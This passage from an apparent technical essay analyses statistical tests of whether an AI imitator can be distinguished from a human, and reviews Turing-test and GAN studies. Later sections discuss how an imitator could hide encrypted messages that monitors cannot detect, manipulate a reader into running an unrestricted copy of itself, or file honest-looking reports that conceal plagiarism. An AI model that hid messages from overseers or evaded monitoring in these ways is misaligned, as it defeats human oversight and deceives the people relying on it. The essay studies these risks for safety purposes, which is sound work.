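4. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part. If one person supplied several outputs, keep them all in the same part, or the discriminator may learn to recognise that person.
5. Train several kinds of discriminator on the training part, tuning them there as much as necessary.
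6. Score each discriminator once on the test part, and report its accuracy with a margin of error.

Step 3 guards against memorization. An imitator that had memorized the person's old answers would pass a comparison with those same answers. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest comparing the machine's outputs with both the training and the held-out data, since a model that has not overfitted should score about the same on each.

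In step 4, using more of the data for training makes the discriminator stronger but leaves less for testing, which makes the score less precise. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this trade-off as a drawback of the method, along with the fact that accuracy counts a barely correct guess the same as a confident one. A developer can recover some of the information that accuracy discards by ranking the test outputs by how human the discriminator rates them and checking whether the human ones rank higher. A developer who tries many discriminators also has to correct for the number tried. With twenty discriminators and a 5% significance level, one on average will appear to beat chance even if the imitator is perfect.

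A fresh discriminator can also succeed by detecting unimportant differences. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran the test on the raw pixels of GAN images, it separated real from fake almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. They then gave the classifier features from a network trained on natural photographs, and the scores distinguished good generators from bad ones. Restricting the classifier to these features was sensible for comparing image generators. In a safety test, each such restriction narrows the class of discriminators that the imitator has passed against, so the operators should report it with the result.

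### From accuracy to distance

Suppose half the test outputs come from each source. Whatever its inner workings, a discriminator that gives a verdict on each output divides all possible outputs into a set S that it calls human and the rest, which it calls machine-made. It is right about a human output with probability P_human(S), and about an imitator's output with probability 1 − P_imitator(S). Therefore

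accuracy = ½ P_human(S) + ½ (1 − P_imitator(S)) = ½ + ½ (P_human(S) − P_imitator(S))

The difference in the last bracket is greatest when S contains every output that the human is likelier to produce than the imitator. Its greatest value is the total variation distance, which gives the first section's rule that the best possible accuracy is one half plus half the distance. A real discriminator has some other set S, usually a worse one, which gives

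total variation distance ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

A measured accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance, because a better discriminator might find a difference that this one cannot detect. An accuracy of 62% means that the distance is at least 0.24. An accuracy of 50% means only that it is at least zero, which is true of any distance.

The formula applies to a judge who sees one output at a time. Judging a human output and a machine output side by side is easier, as in the block-stacking example. If the distance is T, the two distributions share a fraction 1 − T of their probability. With probability (1 − T)², both outputs come from this shared part and the judge can only guess, so accuracy is at most 1 − ½(1 − T)². An accuracy of 75% on pairs therefore implies a distance of at least 0.29, whereas 75% on single outputs implies at least 0.5. Results in the two formats are not directly comparable,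 though people often compare them.

Whether an imitator passes also depends on how much text the judge sees at once. In the first section's example, the person answers A 80% of the time and the imitator does so 60% of the time. The best judge of a single answer is right 60% of the time. Given 25 answers from the same source, the best judge calls the source human if at least 18 are A, and is right 87% of the time. An imitator that nearly passes when judged on single answers can therefore fail clearly when judged on many answers together.

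### How many judgments a pass needs

Against a perfect imitator, a discriminator's accuracy on n test outputs varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 outputs and half a point for 10,000. Suppose the operators want to detect a true accuracy of 50.5%. At a 5% significance level, the measured accuracy must be at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold (80% power), the true accuracy must be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it. The half-point difference must therefore equal 2.80 standard deviations in total, so 0.005 = 2.80/(2√n) and n is about 78,500.

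| True accuracy | Total variation distance is at least | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 194 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 783 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 19,600 |
| 50.5% | 0.01 | 78,500 |
| 50.1% | 0.002 | 1,960,000 |

Halving the gap between the discriminator's accuracy and 50% quadruples the number of test outputs needed. For the 50.5% row, the reference human has to produce about 39,000 new outputs, half of the test set, in addition to any used to train the discriminator. Running several discriminators on the same outputs does not reduce this number, because their errors are not independent.

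These figures are for a two-sided test, which also counts accuracy well below 50% as a difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula is for a one-sided test and gives about 61,800 judgments in the same case. A one-sided test is enough for a freshly trained classifier, because there is no reason to expect it to be systematically wrong, but human judges can be, so the two-sided test suits them better.

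Failing to find a difference is weak evidence when the sample is small. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finnish. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided. The researchers had expected the judges to beat chance, and counted the result as a pass because they didn't. But the 95% confidence interval for 17 correct out of 33 runs from about 35% to 67%. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting that judges do better than chance only if they are right at least about 74% of the time.

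A safety test should presume that the discriminator can tell the imitator's outputs from human ones until the data show otherwise. The operators would set a limit on the discriminator's accuracy in advance, say 50.5%, and record a pass only if the measured accuracy plus its margin of error is below that limit. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, an 80% chance of passing requires about 62,000 judgments. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) also uses a tolerance, in a test of whether a classifier's labels can be distinguished from real ones. But it starts from the hypothesis that the distance is within the tolerance, so a shortage of data favors the system under test. Even a pass on the stricter test limits accuracy only for the discriminators the operators tried and the situations they chose. A later section discusses what such a limit permits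 for rare outputs.

### A first attempt on email

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) ran an early version of this test on Smart Reply, a feature of Google's email app that suggested short answers to messages. Privacy restrictions kept engineers from reading the emails, which made a learned judge appealing. Kannan and Vinyals kept the reply model fixed and took a held-out set of real emails and replies. They replaced half of the human replies with the model's and trained a separate network to identify the human ones.

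The discriminator was right 62.5% of the time, so the distance was at least 0.25. This was a little surprising, because the discriminator was no more powerful than the model it was judging. It had picked up on the model's known tendencies to write replies of the wrong length and overuse stock phrases such as "Thank you". But it relied too heavily on length, favoring long replies even when they were incoherent. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that people would give better ratings to a model that fooled the discriminator more often.

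### Five minutes with a human judge

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran Turing's game with human interrogators, who chatted by text with the person and the machine at the same time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a news article from the university where the work was done, gives the results for games of five minutes:

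| Machine | Interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona prompt | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Nearly 500 people took part across all the experiments, including a separate replication with 15-minute games. The prompt greatly affected the results. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompt, which told the model to be a chilled, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses a bit of slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly replies in under five words. The prompt also included several months of news and an instruction not to show too much knowledge of the world.

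Jones and Bergen count a pass rate of at least 50% as success, which is a reasonable test of whether a machine can convince people but not of whether it is indistinguishable from them. Interrogators picked the persona-prompted GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, so they were right in only 27%. Anyone who knew of this bias could reverse their verdicts and be right in 73%. By the formula for pairs, the distance between this version of GPT-4.5 and the people it played against was therefore at least 0.27. Without the persona, interrogators were right in 64% of games, which implies a distance of at least 0.15. The persona made GPT-4.5 more convincing but may have moved it further from real people. Interrogators picked Llama in 56% of games, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so Llama is the better candidate for a pass.

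Human judges did better in a much larger game. *Who are you?* (2026) describes how over 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model prompted with a persona. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a machine. The 60% figure means little alone, because a player who always answered "machine" would score 100% on it. Sampling error is negligible with so many players, and the models, which were from an earlier generation, clearly did not pass.

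Some researchers use a lower threshold. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people judge machine-written Reddit discussions, says that a machine must fool people more than 30% of the time to pass Turing's test. *Who are you?* points out that this number comes from Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000 and was not his criterion for passing.

Human judgments are also expensive. According to the persona prompt, participants earned $13.75 for eight games. Each game needs two participants, so 78,500 judgments would cost about $270,000 in payments alone.

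### Machine judges on the same conversations

Hager and colleagues, who include Jones, took 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games, leaving out the shortest ones, and asked machine judges to pick the human in each pair. The human figures come from the original interrogators' verdicts on the same pairs.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine had a persona | Machine had no persona |
|---|---|---|---|
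| Human interrogators | 54.6% | 39.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 57.6% | 93.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 95.8% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are general language models that were not trained for this task, and the persona lowered their accuracy as much as it lowered people's. The best judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical traces of language models. It was right on 89.4% of pairs (about 87% to 92% with the margin of error), and the persona made little difference to its accuracy.

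A machine can therefore pass with human judges in a short conversation and still be easy for a classifier to detect. After five-minute conversations, people picked GPT-4.5 and Llama as the human at least as often as they picked the real person, while the classifier GPTZero usually identified the machine from the same text. If we treat the two conversations in a pair as independent, GPTZero's score implies a distance of at least 0.54 between the distributions of human and machine conversations. An ideal judge of single conversations would then be right at least 77% of the time, and GPTZero was right 77.4% of the time when it judged them singly.

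The comparison somewhat favors the machine judges. The interrogators had to think up questions under time pressure, while the machine judges could read the finished conversations without it and use whatever the questions had revealed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also newer than the models they were judging and may have seen much of those models' writing in training. Longer conversations did not reliably make detection easier, though few were very long.

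Hager and colleagues also trained fresh classifiers on these conversations, which is closer to the procedure described above. DistilBERT, a small language model, was right on 78.5% of pairs it had not trained on. Its input included the interrogator's lines, so it may have used signs that the interrogator was growing suspicious. A simpler classifier that only counted words in the other party's lines scored 47.0%, no better than chance, so a test using it alone would have found no difference.

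GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59.0% of the time, although GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never missed it. ELIZA is the crudest machine in the set, but its text doesn't resemble a modern language model's. An off-the-shelf detector can fail on an imitator unlike those it was trained on, and a developer who trains against discriminators may well produce such an imitator. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) also found detection harder when a classifier trained on one machine was tested on others. The discriminators in a final test therefore need to be trained on the imitator being tested.

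### One sentence is often enough

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, asked nine open-weight language models to write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. Eight of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth had 70 billion. For each model and platform, they trained a new classifier, based on the small language model BERT, to separate the model's replies from an equal number of human ones. They measured each classifier's accuracy on held-out replies and averaged it over three training runs.

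When the prompt included a description of the user, the usual method at the time, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Adding ten of the user's replies and some of their earlier posts on related subjects helped the models more than the description did. With the best set-up for each model, those not trained to follow instructions did best, but the classifier was still right about 75% to 85% of the time. A single sentence was therefore enough to show that the distance was 0.5 or more. The 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones.

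Pagan and colleagues then had each model write 20 replies to every post and used a second, simpler classifier to pick the one that looked most human. This lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points in most cases, but never to 50%. Much as with a discriminator left over from training, another classifier could still detect replies chosen to fool the first. The chosen replies were also less like the particular user's real reply, even though they sounded more like people in general. On Reddit, the typical similarity in meaning fell from 0.25 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 is identical.

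Some of the design's departures from the procedure above made the models easier to detect, and others made them harder to detect. The models did not see the whole conversation that the human had seen, which gave the classifier an extra way to tell model messages from human ones. The human messages were also a random selection, not replies to the same posts. But they came from the same collection as the style examples and fine-tuning data, so a model that copied old replies would have looked more human than it was.

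*Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) had already found that a BERT classifier was better than human judges at telling machine-written replies to hateful posts from human ones, for every method of generating the replies. One reason was that some of the human replies were so formulaic that the judges thought a machine had written them.

None of these studies tested an imitator trained to pass for one reference human, and most of the models they tested date from 2024 or early 2025. Hager and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for newer models. Machines are also not always better judges than people. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for spoken conversation, human listeners classified 72.8% of dialogues correctly. Nine AI models that could process speech averaged 45.3%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 62.8%. Several of the nine labeled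 nearly every conversation as human. These were off-the-shelf models that had not been trained for the task. A developer who relied on them alone would have missed differences that ordinary listeners could hear.

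## Differences a discriminator misses

An imitator may behave quite unlike the person it imitates even if no discriminator does better than chance across two million judgments. Collecting more outputs won't solve this if the discriminators are too weak to recognise the difference, or if the difference is easy to produce but practically impossible to detect without information they lack.

### A discriminator that knows grammar but not content

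Taylor and colleagues give the example of a discriminator that can detect differences in grammar but not in content. Suppose users ask whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products. The person always answers "No, it isn't", while the imitator answers "Yes, it is" half the time. A discriminator that could distinguish the answers by content would be right 75% of the time. One that checks only grammar gives both answers the same score, so its accuracy stays at 50% no matter how many answers it gets.

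Developers can look for such blind spots by testing the discriminator on deliberately wrong answers, much as Li and colleagues did with random replies, but this finds only the blind spots that someone thought to check for.

### What a limited discriminator accepts

Even a discriminator that responds to content has a finite size. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what it means to fool a neural network with p parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They defined the neural net distance as

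the largest value of |E_human[D(y)] − E_imitator[D(y)]| over all discriminators D of that size

If D could be any function with values between 0 and 1, this quantity would be the total variation distance. With a limit on p, it can be close to zero even when the total variation distance is close to 1.

Suppose an imitator memorizes m randomly chosen outputs from the person and repeats one of them at random each time. Any one discriminator's average score over these m outputs is probably close to its average over everything the person might write, just as a poll of m voters is probably close to the result for the whole electorate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the two averages differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With N possible discriminators, the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most N times that. Once m exceeds ln(2N)/(2ε²), this chance is below 1,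 so at least one list of m outputs must fool all N discriminators to within ε.

If each parameter takes 16 bits, there are at most 2^(16p) discriminators, which gives these figures:

| Parameters in the discriminator | Outputs that keep its accuracy at or below 55% | Outputs that keep it at or below 50.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 555,000 | 55 million |
| 1 million | 555 million | 55 billion |

The proof by Arora and colleagues, which also covers continuous parameters, shows that the required list length grows roughly as p/ε². Such a list can be long and still hold only a small fraction of what people might write. An email that involves 40 independent two-way choices has over a trillion versions. If the person uses them all equally often, 55 billion memorized emails cover about 5% of them. With a suitably chosen list, no million-parameter network can judge single emails correctly more than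 50.5% of the time, but a discriminator that had the list would be right 97.5% of the time.

Giving the discriminator more human outputs does not help, because it is limited by its size. Testing against outputs that the imitator never trained on therefore does not fully guard against memorization. Arora and colleagues add that if human vision works like a moderately sized network, images from an imitator that memorizes could also look realistic to people.

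### Counting duplicates

The theorem proves that an imitator with little variety can fool the discriminator, but not that training produces one. To test whether it does, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox, which is that in a room of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. If an imitator has N equally likely outputs, a sample of s contains a duplicate with probability of about 1 − e^(−s²/2N), which reaches 50% when s is about 1.2√N. Arora and Zhang used the simpler rule that if samples of size s often contain duplicates, the imitator has about s² outputs.

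They applied the test to image generators of the time. Exact duplicates were unlikely, so a program picked the 20 most similar pairs in each sample and a person decided whether any pair showed essentially the same image.

| Generator and subject | Sample size at which duplicates became likely | Estimated distinct images | Real images of that subject in the data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 | over 200,000 |
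| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1 million | over 200,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars | 50 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Stacked GAN, ships | 500 | 250,000 | 6,000 |

These estimates are rough. The fuller formula lowers DCGAN's from 160,000 faces to about 115,000. But even a million faces is far fewer than one would expect from the possible combinations of features, hair, expression and lighting. The duplicates were not copies of training images, so a search for memorized examples would not have revealed the lack of variety. When Arora and Zhang enlarged only DCGAN's discriminator, variety grew almost in proportion to its size and then levelled off. They called this a crude first experiment, but the growth fits the theory.

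These results are from 2017 and are weak evidence about current language models. The method is still useful, because a program that looks for duplicates in a batch can find a fault that a much larger discriminator misses when it sees one output at a time. Duplicates are harder to interpret when some outputs are naturally common. If a single output has a 10% probability, a sample of 20 has a 61% chance of containing it at least twice, however varied the rest are. A person who often writes "Thanks, will do" would seem to lack variety by this test, so the number of duplicates in a model's batch should be compared with the number in an equally large batch of the person's own outputs.

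### Differences that a larger discriminator also misses

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives strong evidence that a discriminator can miss important differences even when it is much larger than the imitator. The argument uses pseudorandom generators, which are formulas that stretch a short string of random bits into a longer one that still looks random.

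Chen and colleagues used a generator that turned 50 random bits into 200, calculating each output bit from five of the input bits. The real source was 200 independent coin flips. The generator can produce at most 2^50 of the 2^200 possible strings, so a discriminator with a list of those strings would almost never be wrong. The researchers trained four neural networks, with one to four hidden layers, to tell the two sources apart, and none succeeded.

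Their theorem extends this to a wide range of real sources. If certain pseudorandom generators are secure, as cryptographers widely believe, then each of these sources has a simple imitator that is far from it but that no discriminator of polynomial size can detect, even one far larger and deeper than the imitator. Polynomial size means that the size grows no faster than some fixed power of the output's length, which covers anything a developer could build for long outputs.

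Chen and colleagues built their imitator deliberately and think ordinary training is quite unlikely to produce one like it. They also show that proving an imitator passes would be hard, even if it only had to imitate pure random numbers and fool a quite restricted class of discriminators. Such a proof for an explicit imitator whose output is sufficiently longer than its random input would settle a long-standing open problem in the theory of computation.

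### Messages in the outputs

Jessica Taylor raised a related worry about imitators of people. She and her colleagues describe a system A that draws cats, a system B that checks A's pictures for hidden messages, and an outside party C. C publishes a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the private key needed to read it. If part of each picture would normally be random, A can put an encrypted message there instead. Without the private key, B cannot distinguish the message from random detail, even if B is more intelligent than A.

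Taylor and colleagues also give a less exotic example, in which a system meant to write original novels plagiarizes an obscure book and rewords it enough to defeat a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would notice, but the reviewer would first have to find the original. In the comments under *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, Christiano made the more general point that a system needs to pick only one change to alter a distribution in an important way, while a discriminator has to consider every change that might matter.

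Taylor and Houshalter disagreed in the same comments about whether anyone would read such a message. Houshalter thought no sensible operator would communicate with the system through encryption, and that asking for this would give the machine away. Taylor replied that the system would not need to ask. In Taylor's example, Bob's public key is on the internet, and Bob suspects that a clever AI might be sending him stock tips, so he tries to decrypt the system's published pictures with his private key. If the system predicts this, it can include some real tips along with text that manipulates Bob into running an unrestricted copy of it.

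Houshalter thought this very unlikely. The system would have to produce large files such as images, know that somebody meant to decode them, and get past statistical checks, which are possible because the fine detail of real images is not perfectly random. Such checks limit where a message could be hidden, but a well-encrypted message can pass for ordinary variation wherever the person's outputs are truly unpredictable. Houshalter also suggested showing the outputs only to a small group. That would keep them from Bob, but it would also limit the system's usefulness for writing research papers, which is what Houshalter wanted it for. Taylor regarded such measures as a form of boxing and expected them to work only up to a limited level of capability.

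Christiano doubted that the problem was directly relevant to a system whose only goal is imitation, though he acknowledged that it might turn out to be. If the imitator's reward depends only on the discriminator's output, an undetectable message doesn't change the reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages including one. Christiano said he would prefer training that pushed only towards the behavior people want.

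The risk therefore depends on what else the system is trained to achieve. Houshalter's imitator is also trained to produce answers that a human judge will approve, which could give it an incentive to influence people. Developers add a similar incentive when they train an imitator further on human ratings, and may do so when they train it over whole runs, as Ho and Ermon did. An imitator trained only to imitate single outputs is the least concerning.

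In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues report that large language models are beginning to show some ability to hide messages, and that the field lacks principled methods of detecting this. Classical methods need a known distribution of message-free signals for comparison. An imitation test can use samples of the person's own outputs for this, but they do not help detect a well-encrypted message.

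### More computing power

Houshalter's main answer was to give the discriminator much more computing power than the imitator. Taylor replied that the discriminator would need exponentially more. If the only way to break a cipher is to try every key, each extra binary digit in the key doubles the work. A discriminator with a thousand times more power can therefore break a key about ten digits longer, while encrypting with the longer key takes the imitator very little extra computation.

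A more powerful discriminator does help when the weaker one misses differences only for lack of power, as in the grammar example, but the imitator may then be unable to pass at all. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (2023) studies how to learn an imitation of a single unknown object, and concludes that the imitator needs computing power at least comparable to the discriminators'. If the same is true of imitating people, there may be no imitator that can pass Houshalter's stronger discriminator.

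*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a guarantee for language models that also depends on relative size. It applies to recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. If training minimizes the next-token loss, a large enough model is indistinguishable from its training text to every recurrent discriminator up to a chosen size that examines k tokens at a time. The developer doesn't need to have any of these discriminators. But the model size in the theorem grows in proportion to the discriminator's size and to the fourth power of 1/ε, where ε is the advantage allowed to the discriminator, so halving ε multiplies the model size by 16. The guarantee does not cover larger discriminators or passages longer than k tokens.

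### Looking inside the imitator

A message has to exist in readable form somewhere before the imitator encrypts it, so a discriminator with access to the imitator's internal calculations might find it. Christiano thought this was the best approach for systems trained to win a rater's approval, but recognized that it fails for adversarial imitation. Human outputs don't come with network activations, so a discriminator that receives activations along with an output can always identify the output as the machine's, however good the imitation. Its verdicts then no longer provide information the imitator can use to improve.

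The developer could have the discriminator compare only outputs and have a separate inspector examine the imitator's internal state for signs of deception. The inspector would have to recognise misbehavior without a human example for comparison. Imitation was appealing partly because nobody had to specify misbehavior in advance, and this arrangement gives up some of that advantage.

### A report with each output

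Christiano also suggested that a system produce a report with each action to help an overseer evaluate the action. In the plagiarism case, the report would list the books the story draws on. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows what form such reports should take in general. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and neither the list nor a check for messages would expose a problem the designers had not anticipated.

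The system also needs a reason to report honestly. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses a version in which the system is rewarded for the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. This reward can favor concealment when an honest explanation lowers the evaluation. Suppose a plagiarized story earns 10 points if the overseer doesn't know its source and 2 if the report reveals it. If an honest report earns a bonus of 5, the system gets 7 points for revealing the source and 10 for concealing it. The bonus would have to exceed 8 for honesty to score higher.

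In an imitation test, the person would have to write reports too, or the discriminator could identify the machine by its reports. But the imitator would then learn to copy the person's reports. If the person always truthfully reports that a picture contains no hidden message, the imitator learns to report the same, even when its own picture contains one. The discriminator cannot tell that this report is false unless it can detect the message.

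### Likelihood training

Taylor's remedy was likelihood training, which doesn't reward hidden messages because it never scores the imitator's outputs. Arbital lists this as the method's one advantage.

The loss also penalizes a hidden message that nobody can read. Suppose the random part of the person's pictures has a trillion equally likely patterns, and an imitator uses only a million of them, all carrying its message. The imitator gives zero probability to 999,999 out of every million patterns that the person produces, so its average loss is infinite.

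A low enough loss therefore limits how accurate any discriminator can be, even one with Bob's private key. No result from a bounded discriminator provides such a limit. If the imitator's average loss on a whole output exceeds a perfect imitator's by δ, the total variation distance is at most √(δ/2) by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that Cao and Vempala also use. If δ is 0.02 nats, the distance is at most 0.1 and no discriminator can be right more than 55% of the time.

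δ is hard to measure because the operators don't know a perfect imitator's loss. The limit also applies only to the model whose loss they measured. If they later train that model for approval or task success, they have to measure δ again.

### When a bounded discriminator is enough

*Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) describes three kinds of indistinguishability used in cryptography. Two distributions are perfectly indistinguishable if they are identical, statistically indistinguishable if the distance between them is negligible, and computationally indistinguishable if no discriminator of feasible size can detect a difference. A test with trained discriminators can at best give evidence of the computational kind.

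Some researchers consider it sufficient for a model to fool discriminators with limited computing power. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) defines success relative to a stated class of discriminators and a tolerance. If the class contains every efficient computation, no scientist can refute the model by observation alone. According to *Defensive Generation* (2026), the motivation for this approach is that a model is effectively the real source if no computation can tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar in their conclusion. People and programs that use the outputs presumably have limited computing power too, so an imitation that fools every efficient algorithm should be good enough for them.

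This argument fails in practice for Bob, whose computer is no more powerful than the discriminator but who has a private key. The class of all efficient programs includes one that contains his key and can distinguish the imitator from the person. No developer could find that program by training, so an imitator can fool every discriminator anyone can build and still be distinguishable by a program in the full class.

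The person with the extra information may also be an attacker. Suppose the reference human's job includes choosing random passwords, and the imitator picks them from a long list that an outsider also has. If the list contains a million passwords, the birthday test will probably find a duplicate among the first 1,200 picked. If it contains a trillion, the operators would need about 1.2 million passwords to have an even chance of finding one. Until a duplicate appears, the passwords look as random as the person's, but the outsider can guess any of them in at most a trillion tries.

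## What a pass implies about rare, consequential outputs

Suppose the discriminators have none of the blind spots described in the previous section, and each kind of situation comes up exactly as often in use as in the test. (The next section drops the second assumption.) An imitator that passes can still produce harmful outputs, but the test result puts an upper limit on how many.

### How much harm a pass allows

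Let S be a set of harmful outputs. By the reasoning that linked accuracy to distance earlier, a discriminator that calls everything in S machine-made and everything else human has

accuracy = ½ + ½ (P_imitator(S) − P_human(S))

If no discriminator in the class is right more than ½ + d/2 of the time, it follows that

P_imitator(S) ≤ P_human(S) + d

This holds for every harmful event that some discriminator in the class can test for, including events that nobody thought of in advance. Few other safety tests are this general. But d is added to the human's rate, so it does not shrink when the human would almost never cause the harm. The accuracy limit of 50.5% used earlier as an example of a pass gives d = 0.01. Even if the human never causes the harm, the imitator could cause it 10,000 times in a million outputs.

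The operators can tighten the limit, but the number of judgments needed rises steeply. The third column below gives the number needed for a perfect imitator to have an 80% chance of passing. Checking the imitator's outputs directly for the harm and finding none takes less work and establishes the same limit on harm with 95% confidence. The last column gives the number of outputs to check.

| Limit on accuracy | Harmful outputs still possible per million | Judgments needed | Harm-free outputs needed |
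|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 10,000 | 62,000 | 300 |
| 50.05% | 1,000 | 6.2 million | 3,000 |
| 50.005% | 100 | 620 million | 30,000 |
| 50.00005% | 1 | 6.2 trillion | 3 million |

The accuracy test needs so many outputs because the discriminator can only guess whether an ordinary output came from a human or the model, and chance variation in those guesses hides the effect of a few harmful outputs. Counting harmful outputs directly avoids this problem and requires no human outputs. But someone has to decide beforehand what counts as harmful, which imitation was meant to make unnecessary, and then check every output.

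### One catastrophe in a million

Suppose an imitator matches its reference human exactly, except that one output in a million is a catastrophe the human would never cause. The total variation distance between their output distributions is 0.000001, so the best possible judge of single outputs is right 50.00005% of the time. If the operators test 100,000 of the imitator's outputs, the chance that the sample contains a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 10%. Ten million outputs in use will contain ten catastrophes on average, and the chance that they contain none is about 1 in 22,000.

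Ten million outputs is not many for a popular system. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model producing one harmful output per million queries would average one a day if it answered a million queries a day. They add that people send language models billions of queries every day.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate of catastrophic outputs is below one in a million, the operators need about three million outputs without a catastrophe, which is the n that solves (1 − 0.000001)^n = 0.05. If one catastrophe occurs, they need about 4.7 million outputs in total, with no second catastrophe. A rate just under one in a million would still produce nearly ten catastrophes, on average, in ten million uses. To bring the chance of any catastrophe in those ten million uses below 1%, the rate must be below about one in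 a billion, and showing that with the same confidence takes about three billion outputs without a catastrophe.

These figures assume that the check never misses a harmful output. If it misses half of them, the operators need twice as many outputs.

### What the training objectives do about it

Training might remove a rare, catastrophic output even if testing would not find it, so we should calculate how much each training objective penalizes the imitator for it. Let ε be the rate at which the imitator produces that output.

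With the best possible discriminator, the adversarial loss exceeds its minimum by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or about ε log 2 here, so the penalty is proportional to the rate ε. When training works by trial and error, the imitator also has to produce a catastrophic output before training can discourage it. At a rate of one in a million, a run that draws 200,000 outputs has an 18% chance of producing at least one.

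Next-word prediction loss is no better at revealing rare catastrophes, because it rises by only about ε, as in the earlier example of one disastrous answer in 10,000. In the two-answer example from the first section, the loss measured on a million human answers has a sampling error of about 0.0006 nats, more than 500 times the rise that a one-in-a-million catastrophe causes.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the imitator from the human looks more promising, because it is infinite if the imitator ever does something the human never does, as the robot does when it stacks slowly. The table gives the penalties in nats.

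| Measure | Catastrophe once in 10,000 | Catastrophe once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in adversarial loss | 0.00007 | 0.0000007 |
| Rise in prediction loss on human outputs | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Divergence of imitator from human, if the human never does it | infinite | infinite |
| The same, if the human does it once in a billion outputs | 0.001 | 0.000006 |

The last two rows show why the infinite penalty is hard to use. It depends on whether the human's probability is exactly zero or one in a billion. We can't tell which from human samples, because a million human outputs would almost certainly contain no case either way.

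The adversarial method of Finn and colleagues minimizes this divergence in the ideal case. In practice, it uses a learned cost in place of the human's true probabilities. A neural network normally gives every output a finite cost, and if the training data contain no catastrophes, they don't determine how high a catastrophe's cost should be.

### Rejecting outputs one at a time

A rare output has little effect on an average score, but a discriminator can also score each output separately before anyone acts on it. Christiano suggested this in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, where the operators may reject any action that the discriminator attributes to the machine. This is the best answer to the problem of rare outputs, and it works very well with an ideal discriminator.

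Suppose the operators reject every output for which D(y), the probability that it came from the human, is below a threshold t. By the first section's formula for the best D(y), any output that gets through satisfies

p_imitator(y) ≤ ((1 − t)/t) × p_human(y)

Summing over all harmful outputs shows that the imitator's rate of harm after screening is at most (1 − t)/t times the human's, or nine times when t = 0.1. A catastrophe that the human never causes never gets through, and one that the human causes once in a billion outputs gets through at most nine times in a billion. The bound is now a fixed multiple of the human's rate, with nothing added, which is the kind of guarantee required for rare events.

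Screening also rejects few outputs if the imitator is good. The share rejected is at most d(1 − t)/(1 − 2t), where d is the total variation distance. For d = 0.01 and t = 0.1, this bound is about 1.1%. The operators could pass the rejected cases to a person.

A learned discriminator's training data probably included no catastrophic outputs. If one in a million of the imitator's outputs is catastrophic, there is a 90% chance that a training sample of 100,000 contains none, and the human's outputs contain none either. The discriminator's score for a catastrophic output therefore depends entirely on how it generalizes from ordinary outputs. Its test accuracy doesn't help the operators judge this, because scoring catastrophic outputs 0 instead of 0.5 changes accuracy by at most 0.00005 percentage points.

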